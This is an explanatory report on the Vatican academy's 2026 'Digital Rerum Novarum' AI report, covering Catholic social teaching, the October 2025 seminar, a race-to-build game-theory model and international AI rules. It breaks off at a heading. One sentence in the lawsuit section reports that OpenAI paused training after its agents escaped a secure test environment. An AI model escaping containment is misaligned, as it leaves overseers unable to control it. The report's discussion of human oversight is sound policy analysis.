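# The "Digital Rerum Novarum" report on artificial intelligence by the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences

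## Catholic social teaching and the academy behind the report

"Digital Rerum Novarum" is a 14-page report on artificial intelligence (AI) that the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, a research body at the Vatican, released on 22 January 2026. It grew out of a seminar of about fifty experts that the academy and Notre Dame Law School held at the Vatican in October 2025. The title refers to *Rerum Novarum* ("Of New Things"), Pope Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching. Modern Catholic social teaching, the body of doctrine on work, property, the state and peace, took shape from *Rerum Novarum*, and later popes have added to it. The report's title suggests that AI will change working life as deeply as the factory did, and that the Church should respond as it did then.

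### What Leo XIII argued in 1891

Leo XIII began by complaining that the old craft guilds had disappeared in the previous century and nothing had replaced them, leaving workers "isolated and helpless" against their employers and "the greed of unchecked competition". He wrote that a small number of very rich men controlled both hiring and trade, and he compared the position of the poor under them to slavery.

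The socialists of the time proposed to hand private property over to the community, and Leo XIII spent much of the letter attacking that remedy. He argued that people work in order to own something. If a labourer saves part of his pay and buys land, the land is "his wages under another form", and a state that takes it into common ownership takes away his freedom to dispose of what he earned. Leo also argued that people, unlike animals, which act on instinct, reason about the future and so need lasting possession of the things that will feed them later. Parents need property to pass on to their children, he wrote, and the family is older than the state. He expected that nobody would exert their talents under common ownership, and that wealth would dry up. Some objected that God gave the earth to everyone. Leo replied that God had assigned no part of it to anyone and had left the division to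 human industry and law, and that those who own no land still live from its produce through their labour.

He did put limits on owners. He wrote that the right to possess money is different from the right to use it as one likes, and that people who have met their own needs owe some of what remains to the poor. But he classed this as a duty of charity, not justice, except in extreme cases, and he did not think human law should enforce it. He allowed the state to control how owners used their property for the public good, but not to take the property itself, either directly or through heavy taxation. He wanted the law to turn as many people as possible into owners.

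On wages, Leo XIII opposed the defenders of free contract, who held that an employer who pays the agreed sum has done all that justice requires. He granted part of this. Labour is personal, in that a man's strength is his own, and if nothing more were at stake he could sell it for any price or give it away. But labour is also necessary, because people have a duty to stay alive and the poor can get the means to do so only by working. Wages must therefore be enough to support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner", whatever the employer and worker agree. A worker who accepts less out of need or fear is a victim of force. The argument depends on the premise that the poor can live only by earning, which was safe in 1891. If machines took over most paid work, people would still have a right to a livelihood, but something other than wages would have to provide it.

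Leo XIII wanted workers' associations and similar boards to settle wages and hours, with the state as a backup. He said government must step in when the public or any one class faces a harm that nothing else can prevent, but must do no more than the remedy requires. He said the poor had a special claim to protection because the rich can shield themselves. He defended unions as a natural right and argued that a state that banned them would contradict the principle of its own existence, since states also arise from people's tendency to join together. He distrusted many existing unions, which he believed secret leaders were running on un-Christian lines, and he urged Catholics to form their own.

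Parts of the letter have dated badly. Leo XIII thought that unequal fortunes were natural and even useful, and that women were naturally suited to work in the home.

### The principles that later popes drew out

Leo XIII already wrote of the common good and human dignity. Pius XI set out subsidiarity systematically in 1931, during the Depression, and Paul VI gave "integral" development its meaning in the 1960s. The newest official account of all these terms is *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical on AI by Leo XIV (2026). Its definitions are mostly old, but it also applies the terms to AI. The report could not draw on those applications because the encyclical was published four months later.

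Dignity comes first, because the other principles rest on it. Leo XIV describes it as a gift from God that precedes anything a person does, so that no failure, illness or poverty can reduce it. He distinguishes this from looser senses of the word, which refer to how well people behave, how they live or how they see themselves, and which can rise and fall. When an employer ranks staff by an algorithm's productivity score, the ranking may therefore reflect their output but not their dignity in this first sense.

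The Second Vatican Council, an assembly of bishops that met in the 1960s, defined the common good as the set of social conditions that let people and groups flourish. Leo XIV stresses that it is more than the sum of individual benefits, because people create it only through their dealings with one another. A chatbot could please all its users and still damage the common good if it made the public information they share less reliable.

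Catholic teaching on property has shifted since 1891. The universal destination of goods is the principle that God meant the world's goods for everyone. Leo XIII mentioned that gift mainly to deny that it ruled out private ownership. Leo XIV, following John Paul II, gives the common claim priority over the right to private property and holds that people own goods so that those goods may better serve everyone. He also adds patents, algorithms, digital platforms, infrastructure and data to a list of goods that included land, water and air. On this view, if a few companies own the most capable AI systems and don't give others adequate access, they violate the principle. The principle alone cannot settle how much access would be adequate.

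Subsidiarity means that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them well. Higher authorities must not take over what families, associations and local communities can do for themselves, but must help these groups do it, so the principle does not support a government that simply withdraws. Pius XI was thinking mainly of the nation state and the smaller bodies within it. Leo XIV argues that large technology companies, which decide who gets access and what people see, have replaced the state as the highest level in digital life. He asks them to accept independent checks on their systems, explain their algorithms, share data fairly and give people some way to appeal.

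Subsidiarity may be the hardest of the principles to apply. In 2007, nearly twenty years before the report, Mary Ann Glendon, a Harvard law professor who was then the academy's president, wrote in *John Paul II's Challenges to the Social Sciences* that there was "still too little understanding" of which tasks suit which level, and that the answer would vary with time and place. She also thought Catholic thinkers had done little to apply the idea to relations among nations, because Pius XI had taken the authority of the nation state for granted. Anyone who wants worldwide rules for AI has to fill that gap.

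Solidarity is the duty of people and nations to take responsibility for one another. Leo XIV ties it closely to subsidiarity, since local control alone turns into the defence of private interests and solidarity alone turns into a kind of welfare that leaves people passive. Applied to AI, solidarity obliges those who build and govern the technology to consider its effects on other peoples and future generations, not only the immediate gains to a few.

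Integral human development is the development of the whole person and of every person, and economic growth is only one part of it. By this standard, a country would not have developed if it grew richer through AI but pushed the burdens onto poorer regions or left its own people more isolated.

These principles rule some things out but leave a great deal open, which was one motive for the seminar. Its principal organiser was Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame and a member of the academy. As Turner reports in *Pope Leo's AI Moment*, Carozza thought the Church's principles true and valuable but stated "at a level of generality that made it hard to apply them", above all to technology. He also wanted the Church to learn from what was happening and revise its understanding of what its principles require.

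### The academy and its authority

The report takes its title from the encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, which also led to the academy's founding. John Paul II announced the plan for the academy in December 1991, the encyclical's centenary year, and founded it on 1 January 1994. In the founding letter, *Socialium Scientiarum* (1994), he asked it to promote the social, economic, political and legal sciences and so provide material that the Church can use to develop its social doctrine.

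The pope appoints the academy's members. According to a Vatican profile of the academies, it must have between 20 and 40, and he chooses them for their competence in a social science, regardless of religious denomination. The academy runs its own affairs but keeps close ties to a Vatican department, now the one responsible for integral human development. GCatholic's *Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences*, an entry in an online Church directory, lists Sister Helen Alford, a Dominican, as president since 2023 and Cardinal Peter Turkson as chancellor since 2022.

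Glendon called the academy a "think tank", which fairly describes the standing of its texts. An encyclical carries the magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops. A doctrinal note comes from a Vatican department with the pope's approval. The academy's role, under its founding letter, is only to provide material from which others may develop doctrine, and a Catholic can reject a proposal in one of its reports without dissenting from Church teaching. Carozza evidently saw the academy's role this way. After the seminar, he told Turner that he and his colleagues were still waiting for "some sort of magisterial statement from the pope" to bring the Church's many voices on AI together.

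Detailed policy proposals would not have been binding even in a document of higher rank. John Paul II, in *Discours du Saint-Père Jean-Paul II aux participants à la session inaugurale* (1994), told the first members that the Church is not competent to conduct scientific analysis, has no technical solutions and endorses no model of society. He wanted the academicians to help find solutions to people's concrete problems based on social justice. Glendon admitted in 2007 that the academy had not moved easily from study to practical recommendations, though she thought it had come to understand several problems better, including changes in work and globalisation. Recommending policies on AI is therefore the kind of work the academy has found hardest.

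### The Vatican on AI before the seminar

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a sister body that works on medical ethics, released the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. McKeown's *The Catholic Church's response to AI* lists the Call's principles as transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Companies including Microsoft and Cisco have signed it. Most of these principles could appear in any corporate code of ethics, which probably made the Call easier to sign but leaves little in it that is distinctively Catholic.

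Two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note of about 30 pages, in January 2025 under Pope Francis. Its central argument is about what "intelligence" means. Engineers define intelligence by function, so a machine has it if its outputs match those of a person doing the same task. In the Christian tradition, intelligence belongs to the whole person, who has a body, grows up, forms relationships and seeks truth for its own sake. On this account, matching outputs shows only that a machine performs tasks, and the note concludes that AI does not think.

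Someone who believes that thinking is simply the right kind of function will not accept this, and no test of a machine's performance could settle the disagreement, because it is about the definition of thinking. The note's description of AI systems as typically built for specific and limited jobs is also out of date, since general-purpose models now do most of the jobs it gives as examples, such as translating, answering questions and making images. This does not undermine the main argument, which does not depend on how many tasks a machine can do. The note is less consistent about whether AI's limits are permanent. It calls some of them "inherent", but its claim that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" leaves open the possibility that a future machine could.

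Francis died a few months later, and on 8 May 2025 the cardinals elected Leo XIV. Two days later he told them why he had chosen the name. According to Crux's *Pope Leo says he chose name due to revolution of artificial intelligence* (2025), he gave several reasons, but the main one was that Leo XIII had addressed the social question "in the context of the first great industrial revolution". He said the Church now offers its social teaching in response to another industrial revolution and to developments in AI, which "pose new challenges for the defense of human dignity, justice and labor" (quoted by McKeown).

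He spoke about AI several more times before the seminar. In June he told a conference on AI and corporate governance that people must judge AI by its effect on human material, intellectual and spiritual well-being. In July, in a message to the AI for Good Summit, he repeated the sentence from *Antiqua et Nova* about moral discernment almost word for word. The version that McKeown quotes lacks "currently", so it reads as a claim about AI in general rather than about the machines of 2025. LaPresse (2025) reported that in September he told a meeting of theologians that "an exclusively ethical approach" to AI was not enough, and that ethics needed a view of what a human being is.

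Carozza and his colleagues were already planning the seminar when Leo XIV became pope. Carozza told Turner that the election gave their work "an added dimension".

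## The October 2025 seminar and the report of January 2026

The seminar met on 16 and 17 October 2025 at the Casina Pio IV in the Vatican, and the academy released the report three months later. Notre Dame Law School, which co-sponsored the seminar, published the fullest account of it, *Notre Dame Faculty Contribute to Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican*. This description draws on that account and on others by participants and journalists. They cover what the experts discussed but do not establish which ideas the academy included in the report, whom it addressed, or how firmly it worded each recommendation.

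### The organisers and their aims

The seminar was planned before Leo XIV's election and would probably have taken place under any pope, but his speeches influenced the preparations. Perla Khattar, a doctoral student at Notre Dame who helped organise the seminar, said that one of her favourite tasks was tracing what he had said about AI since he took office. Turner presents the meeting as a response to Leo, writing that the participants were taking up his call in June for "a serene and informed discussion" of AI.

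Carozza gave opening remarks with Cardinal Turkson, the academy's chancellor, and Sister Helen Alford, its president. Gustavo Béliz, a former Argentine minister and a member of the academy, also helped to organise the seminar. The seminar's abstract, which a Brazilian university library holds under the title *Digital Rerum Novarum* (2025), describes the purpose as answering the Church's appeal to "create and use AI for peace, social justice, and integral human development".

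This fits the middle position that Carozza described to Turner. The organisers wanted to avoid both a "naive celebration of techno-utopianism", in which technology solves every moral problem, and predictions that it will wipe out humanity. He cited Leo XIV's view of technology as a fruit of human creativity and said there were many examples of people using it for the common good. Such examples are a good answer to someone who thinks technology always does harm, but a weaker one to someone who expects extinction, who can agree that today's systems are useful and still fear far more capable ones. Only evidence about those systems can settle how likely the danger is, and an estimate does not become more plausible by falling between two others.

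Not all the speakers took a moderate position. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame who spoke on AI as a weapon, said afterwards that the Vatican was fostering answers to AI's "planet-ending, humanity-ending potential".

Carozza himself worries about people who survive and go on living with the technology. He told Turner that it is quickly displacing reason, freedom, judgement, choice and people's grasp of what is true. In the mildest sense, he said, AI influences these capacities, in a stronger sense it displaces them, and in the strongest it manipulates them. The distinction matters for policy. Teachers and newspapers also influence people's judgement, and few would want a law against that. A ban on manipulation would not cover an official who has stopped judging and approves whatever a program recommends, because nobody has deceived him. People often hand over their judgement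 willingly to save effort.

Cory Andrew Labrecque, a bioethicist at Université Laval who spoke in a session on human dignity, told Turner that the Church will first ask whether a tool is replacing "invaluable human acts" or assisting them. This test is harder to apply than it sounds, partly because people disagree about which acts are invaluable and partly because the answer may depend more on the employer than on the tool. For example, software that writes up nurses' notes assists the nurses if they spend the time they save with patients, but it helps to replace some of the care if the hospital cuts staff instead.

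Béliz places the moral problem earlier, with the people who design the systems. In an interview with Fundación Pablo VI, a Spanish Catholic foundation, shortly before the encyclical appeared in May 2026, he said that judges and penalties have their place but come after the damage. He noted that engineers and programmers decide whether a model can act without human intervention, and that many products are designed to be addictive. He therefore wants them to take a Hippocratic oath, as doctors do. But licensing bodies can stop a doctor who breaks medical ethics from practising, and most programmers need no licence. Without a similar system, a programmer who refused to build an addictive product could lose the job to someone else.

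As well as oaths, Béliz wants a binding global treaty with sanctions, and talks among governments, companies, workers and universities. These are his own views in 2026 and are not evidence of the report's position.

### The programme and the participants

The organisers arranged the seminar around four themes. Three were how the Church's social teaching applies to AI, how to regulate the technology worldwide, and how AI could serve "a New Era of Social Harmony". The fourth combined work with integral ecology, which in Catholic usage means treating care for nature and care for people as one problem. The seminar's title is slightly misleading, because Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* was mainly about wages, property and unions, and the programme left surprisingly little room for work. The organisers did not treat AI mainly as a labour issue. Carozza told Turner that Leo XIV was emphasising that "what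 is at stake is our understanding of the human being".

According to Notre Dame Law School, the seminar included sessions on AI for integral human development, international standards for responsible AI, sustainable AI, the risks of AI as a weapon, social peace in digital networks, and "cognitive integrity", roughly the protection of people's ability to think for themselves. Another panel dealt with infrastructure and technological sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run and govern the technology it depends on. On this panel, Berggruen Institute co-founder Nathan Gardels argued for new global frameworks to manage the concentration of technological power and data, according to the institute's *Nathan Gardels at Digital Rerum Novarum*.

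Some speakers made practical proposals. O'Connell argued for shifting military AI from offensive to defensive uses. Lisa Schirch, who teaches peace studies at Notre Dame, called for ethics ratings for technology platforms, like the ratings consumers already have for food and car safety. Others made more philosophical arguments. O. Carter Snead, a law professor who works on bioethics, argued that decisions about how to protect people from AI should start from the fact that human beings have bodies. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican note of January 2025, had used a similar idea to deny that machines think. Snead used it to ask what people need to flourish, and love and friendship were central to his answer.

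The speakers also discussed what the law school calls a de facto AI arms race, in which competition pushes states or companies to build AI faster than they otherwise would. They agreed most clearly that humans must always keep final authority over the use and governance of AI. Almost anyone could accept this principle because it can mean very different things. It might require a person to approve each important decision, which would rule out many autonomous systems. Or it might only require that people set the rules and can switch a system off, which would allow a company's software to make thousands of decisions a day without human review. A report that adopted the principle would need to specify one of these readings before a government could apply it.

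About fifty people took part. The law school describes them as theologians, philosophers, economists, social scientists, technologists and policymakers, and Turner adds that some came from think tanks and the technology industry. Nine were from Notre Dame, in law, theology, engineering and peace studies. Neither description mentions trade unions, though some unionists may have attended. The organizers had good reason to include them prominently, since the meeting claimed Leo XIII's legacy.

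The law school names one practical outcome, a network of Latin American institutions that will work together on AI. It does not mention that the participants signed anything.

### The ethics statement that participants are said to have signed

Turner, by contrast, writes that the seminar ended with a statement on AI ethics signed by participants. She quotes a sentence about the duty of the world's more than six billion people of faith to keep AI "secure, safe, ethical, and under human control". A reader could easily take this statement for an early version of the academy's report.

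The sentence comes from another document, the Rome Summit on AI Ethics' *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025). The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a think tank in Washington, quoted it almost word for word on 23 October, when it announced that its president and Snead, a fellow there, had signed the statement. EPPC (2025) credits both the summit and the statement to the American Security Foundation, which has no evident connection with the academy.

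About forty people attended the summit, which took place a few days after the seminar. Deseret News (2025) reported that they issued a ten-page working paper on Wednesday 22 October, after two days of discussion. The newspaper's photographs, dated the same day, show participants signing the joint statement at the Chancellery Palace in Rome. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* dates the signing to 23 October, but the photographs are better evidence.

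The two events were easily confused. Deseret News reported that the summit spent its first day in a hall at the Vatican's Collegio Teutonico. Both groups invoked the pope's phrase about a "serene and informed" discussion, and some of the same people were at both. Snead spoke at the seminar and then signed the summit's statement, and Deseret News lists Carozza among the Catholic leaders at the summit. When Carozza described "the statement" to Turner as a useful summary of the seminar's topics and principles, he may have had either gathering in mind. The seminar's participants could also have signed their own text, but the only sentence Turner quotes at length comes from the summit's statement.

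The academy issued the report, while Jewish and Christian figures signed the joint statement, including the president of the National Association of Evangelicals and a research fellow at the Shalom Hartman Institute in Jerusalem. The documents also have different concerns. Tyler Deaton, who founded the American Security Foundation, was especially concerned about religion itself, calling AI "currently the greatest threat to religious freedom". The summit backed a plan for four universities, including Notre Dame, to build a tool that grades AI programs on how accurately they portray faith.

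The mix-up matters most for superintelligence, which the signatories define as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They declared that nobody should develop it until people agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". Nothing in the accounts of the seminar supports the conclusion that a Vatican academy demanded this, but anyone who relied on Turner's account could reach it.

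It is also unclear whether the demand would ever allow superintelligence. The word "until" suggests that it could go ahead once its builders met the conditions. But the signatories also describe superintelligence as AI that "moves beyond tools" and say that AI can truly serve humanity only if it remains a tool, which together seem to rule it out for good. Nor do the signatories explain who would have to agree or how anyone would measure what the public wants.

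### One more statement among many

Carozza doubted how much another document could achieve. "There are a lot of statements on AI", he told Turner, and it often seemed to him that each one, including those from the Church, was "just starting over from ground zero". He thought his own group's contribution was important but that unity was more urgent.

Groups meeting in or near the Vatican produced at least three texts on AI in three months. The summit's text of 22 October 2025 came first. Supporters then signed *The Dignity of Children and Adolescents in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a declaration by the Fondazione Child and Child Dignity Alliance, in Vatican City on 13 November. The academy's report followed in January 2026.

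The joint statement takes three requirements from the Rome Call of 2020: AI should include everyone, aim at the good of humankind and respect the planet. It also repeats the earlier document's calls for transparency, privacy and security. Groups tend to carry forward the most general parts of such documents, which are the easiest to agree on, but the Rome Call also gave more specific advice. Catholic News Agency reported, for instance, that it recommended that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. Anyone can check whether a company has broken a rule like that, which is much harder with a promise to seek the good of humankind.

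The report therefore adds to the earlier texts only so far as it names who must act, what they must do and what they would have to give up. The seminar's proposals varied on these points. O'Connell's would require armed forces to give up some offensive weapons, and Schirch's ratings would give a company with a poor score a reason to change. The call for human authority over AI would require very little until someone defined it. The value of a 14-page text would lie mostly in how it handled such differences, since a long list of good causes gives a government no idea where to start.

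Its origin may give it another advantage. Philip Larrey, a philosopher at Boston College, told Turner that nations have too many interests at stake to agree on the ethics of AI, and that the Vatican is the only state without a special interest. This is partly convincing, because the Vatican is not competing to build AI and its advice is less open to the suspicion of helping a national industry. But it has firm moral and religious commitments that many governments do not share. It also can't make any government follow its advice, and it can bring rivals together for talks more easily than it can get them to sign a treaty.

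Pope Leo XIV could try to provide the unity that Carozza wanted and the academy could not supply. He signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and spoke at its launch ten days later, as the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records. He also approved a commission on AI that brings several Vatican departments together, a decision OSV News dates to 16 May. Other groups kept issuing statements, but they now had a common text to draw on. In July an assembly of Nobel laureates in Rome launched a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, with six principles of its own. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) names the encyclical as an inspiration for the discussions there.

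## Binding international rules for AI

Participants in the seminar called for international law on AI. Vatican News, the Holy See's news service, reported that they wanted to align the world's separate attempts at AI regulation under one global framework. It would be binding, have "mechanisms for enforcement" and rest on "institutions suited to the digital age", as quoted in Briefly's *God Mode*. PC Gamer's *Catholic church calls for a global AI regulatory framework* reports that participants also called for a halt to the AI arms race, and links this to Leo XIV's appeal for the "audacity of disarmament".

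The two accounts differ on who would support the framework. According to PC Gamer, "big tech institutions themselves" should support it, which would give the companies a say in the rules that bind them. The Vatican News wording is closer to the source and could equally mean new public regulators. Neither account names an institution or a penalty, or explains what would count as racing.

### What the proposals would require

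A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and those states must pass laws that bind the companies on their territory. Enforcing the treaty requires a way to detect breaches, the authority to rule on them, and penalties that exceed what the violator gained.

Negotiators would also have to define the race they wanted to halt. They could cap the computing power a developer may use to train one model. Inspectors could measure this fairly well, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But developers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer chips, so models trained under a fixed cap would still grow more capable every year. A limit on what models can do would address the concern more directly, but a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it, and may choose not to disclose it.

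The other principle from the seminar, that humans keep final authority over AI's use and governance, is harder to turn into a rule. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains one of the most detailed attempts. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. When an organisation uses AI to identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

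Rules like these fail if reviewers have too little time. An official who must review 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. A regulator could check for this by recording how often reviewers overrule the system and by planting recommendations that inspectors know are wrong. Heavy use of AI is not in itself a problem. Schirch told Turner that it could help negotiators weigh the many trade-offs in talks such as the UN's COP30 climate meeting. Delegates who used it that way would still make the decisions.

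The principle also leaves open which humans should have the authority. A powerful system controlled by a single chief executive satisfies it as well as one controlled by a parliament. Competition works against the principle, because a company or army that waits for human approval acts more slowly than one that doesn't. Anyone who keeps people in charge needs some assurance that rivals will do the same.

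### Why competitors race

A simple example from game theory shows why that assurance is hard to get. Suppose two developers, A and B, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell of the table is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
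| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is worth 1 more to A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither developer is reckless.

If A and B sign a declaration promising restraint, none of these numbers change and both still race. A treaty can change them by penalizing developers who race. Let F be the penalty, and p the probability that inspectors catch a developer who races and that the penalty follows. On average, racing is then worth 4 − pF against a rival who holds back and 1 − pF against a rival who races. Holding back is worth 3 and 0 in those cases, so when pF is greater than 1, each developer does better to hold back whatever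 the other does.

A penalty of 4 would cancel the gain from racing alone, but it deters only if the chance of detection is above 25%. If inspectors catch just 5% of violations, the penalty has to exceed 20, five times that gain, and few states or companies would agree to that. If they catch none, no penalty is large enough. This is the argument for putting more effort into verification than into declarations.

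The inspectors' accuracy also matters. If a developer who holds back still has a probability q of being punished, the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1. With a penalty of 4 and a 10% chance of a false accusation, inspectors would need to catch more than 35% of violations.

Among other simplifications, the example has A and B meet only once, whereas real rivals watch each other for years and can respond to cheating by racing from then on. A side that cheated would gain 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) but lose 2 in every later period (1 instead of 3). With these payoffs, the threat of retaliation can keep both sides to the agreement without a court if each values the next period at least a third as much as the present one. But the threat works only if each side can detect cheating, and it fails if a short lead becomes permanent, because the loser can then no longer retaliate.

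The payoffs may also be wrong. A developer might believe that racing alone is dangerous even for the winner, and so value it at 2 instead of 4. It would then prefer to hold back as long as its rival did, and would race only for fear that the rival was racing. Declarations are more useful then because they can reduce that fear, though inspections would reduce it further.

The kind of AI being built matters as well as the speed of development. In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) argues that the industry makes a design error when it builds machines to imitate people, and should build tools that extend what people can do. A treaty that slowed both kinds of work equally would not change that choice. The table also omits everyone except the two developers, including patients who might benefit from faster progress and bystanders whom an accident might harm.

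### The rules that exist now

The closest things to the seminar's framework are the EU's AI Act, a convention on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe (a 46-country organisation separate from the EU), and two bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. No existing agreement comes close to imposing a worldwide halt with penalties.

| | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Status |
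|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters; military and national security uses are exempt | National authorities, and the European Commission for general-purpose models | In force since August 2024. The Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028 |
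| **Council of Europe convention** | States that ratify it, including states outside Europe | Each state at home; a conference of the member states reviews their reports but cannot fine anyone | Open for signature since September 2024. At the start of 2026 it still lacked the five ratifications it needs to take effect |
| **UN scientific panel and dialogue** | Nobody | Nobody | The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026. It scheduled the first dialogue between governments for July 2026 in Geneva and the next for 2027 in New York |

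Only the EU can impose a serious penalty. Its fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for banned uses of AI and 3% for breaches by makers of general-purpose models. But the AI Act regulates products and is not designed to stop an AI race. It has little power over a model that a company trains abroad and keeps for its own use, and none over an army. The EU has also postponed some of the rules, including those on human oversight.

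The convention covers more countries, but its requirements are weaker. Governments can apply its duties directly to private companies or deal with companies in some other way, and it does not cover national defence. The UN panel's job is to summarise evidence. In June 2026 it was preparing its first annual report, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for 'rigorous assessment' of AI*. The diplomat, Monsignor Marco Formica, warned that national and international safeguards were falling further behind the technology. The panel's report might persuade governments that the danger is real if it is good, but it would not show whether a rival was breaking the rules.

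In an essay, CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues for going further because companies' voluntary ethics frameworks have tended to bend "with political winds" and national or regional rules "risk impotence". It finds support in the encyclical for treaty bodies with enforcement powers.

There is a precedent in the history of *Rerum Novarum*. *Todos los caminos conducen a Roma*, de la Fuente's chapter on the Holy See and AI in international law, begins with Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical and moves on to the 1919 Treaty of Versailles. The treaty created the International Labour Organization, in which governments, employers and workers together write conventions on working conditions. The organisation came 28 years after the encyclical, and many other people and movements pushed for it. It still relies mostly on reports, complaints and embarrassment. Labour standards can improve gradually under that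 kind of pressure, but an AI race that a developer could win in a few years leaves much less time.

### The lawsuit over a voluntary slowdown

Companies could try to slow down together without waiting for a treaty. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development and strengthening safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the four rivals broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, which would make subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers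 across the United States.

The plaintiffs argue that the coordination began earlier. They point to a July 2026 statement by senior employees of several AI companies, who face the prisoner's dilemma themselves. The employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

But an ordinary cartel fits the same table. Two firms that both keep prices high might earn 3 each, and each could earn 4 by undercutting the other. Competition law exists to stop them from escaping that dilemma, because their customers gain when the firms fail to keep prices high. A safety pact and a cartel look the same in the table because it leaves out the effects on everyone else. The plaintiffs are, in effect, customers who say the agreement will harm them.

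The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. US courts do not infer one merely because competitors behave alike, and it is not obvious that four executives who praise the same idea in public have promised each other anything. If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, safety may be a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court replied that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the antitrust law.

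The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow its own work for safety. OpenAI did something like this later in September, when it paused training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment, according to a headline alongside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs also accept that the companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies, and said that AI "could kill us all" if that happened.

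On this point they are close to the seminar's participants, who also wanted public rules. Amodei had also seen the legal difficulty, and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated "or at least" enabled talks between the companies. A law requiring all of them to slow down would not be collusion. The suit therefore threatens private pacts but not a treaty. However, private pacts are the quickest form of restraint, and the suit may discourage them while governments negotiate a treaty.

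### Objections to worldwide rules

The countries with the most advanced AI may refuse to accept binding rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The following February, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the UN's scientific panel on AI. The US voted against it, even though the panel has no power over anyone. China has been friendlier to international bodies and proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, but it has not yet had to accept inspections of its data centres.

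Hostile powers have accepted inspections before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. No court could have fined either of them, but each complied because it could see the other doing so and could rearm if the other stopped, much as in the repeated version of the race. The example is encouraging but has serious limits, since missiles are easier to count than computer programs, and the US left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Still, it suggests that a reliable way for the US and China to monitor each other may matter more than a court with power over both, which neither would accept.

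Countries that are behind in AI have their own reason to refuse a halt, since it would preserve the leaders' advantage. In a July 2025 message, the Vatican noted that about 2.6 billion people still lacked access to communication technologies (Holy See Press Office, 2025). Their governments may consider a halt unfair. Negotiators could offer them something in return. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire such weapons. Under a similar bargain for AI, countries that accepted limits on the most dangerous systems would get access to the rest.

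Another objection is that rules slow innovation. If a treaty delayed a good medicine by a year, people it could have saved would die. Formica told the UN that assessing AI rigorously was "an act of responsibility" and did not stand in the way of progress. That is easy to accept for assessment, which is a small burden, but much harder for a halt. The best reply is to keep the binding part narrow, so that it covers the few systems that could do enormous harm and leaves most medical and scientific software alone. Even then, whether the delay is worth it depends on how likely a disaster is, and experts disagree widely about that. The EU postponed its own rules partly out of concern for European competitiveness, which shows that governments worry about slowing innovation even after they have passed a law.

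A single world regulator would also seem to go against the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which favors deciding things locally. And it would be hard to correct, because no country would be free to try something different and show that it worked better.

But the same principle obliges higher authorities to help, and no country can end a race alone. The answer is probably to divide the work. An international body would set limits on the most dangerous systems and check that everyone followed them. National governments would license developers and punish those who broke the rules, while hospitals, schools and local authorities would decide how to use ordinary AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency works in roughly this way, inspecting nuclear material without running any country's power stations. The verb in the Vatican News report, "align", fits this arrangement better than a world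 regulator, though the academy would need to spell out the division for the principle to have any practical effect.

### Whether the Vatican has a special interest

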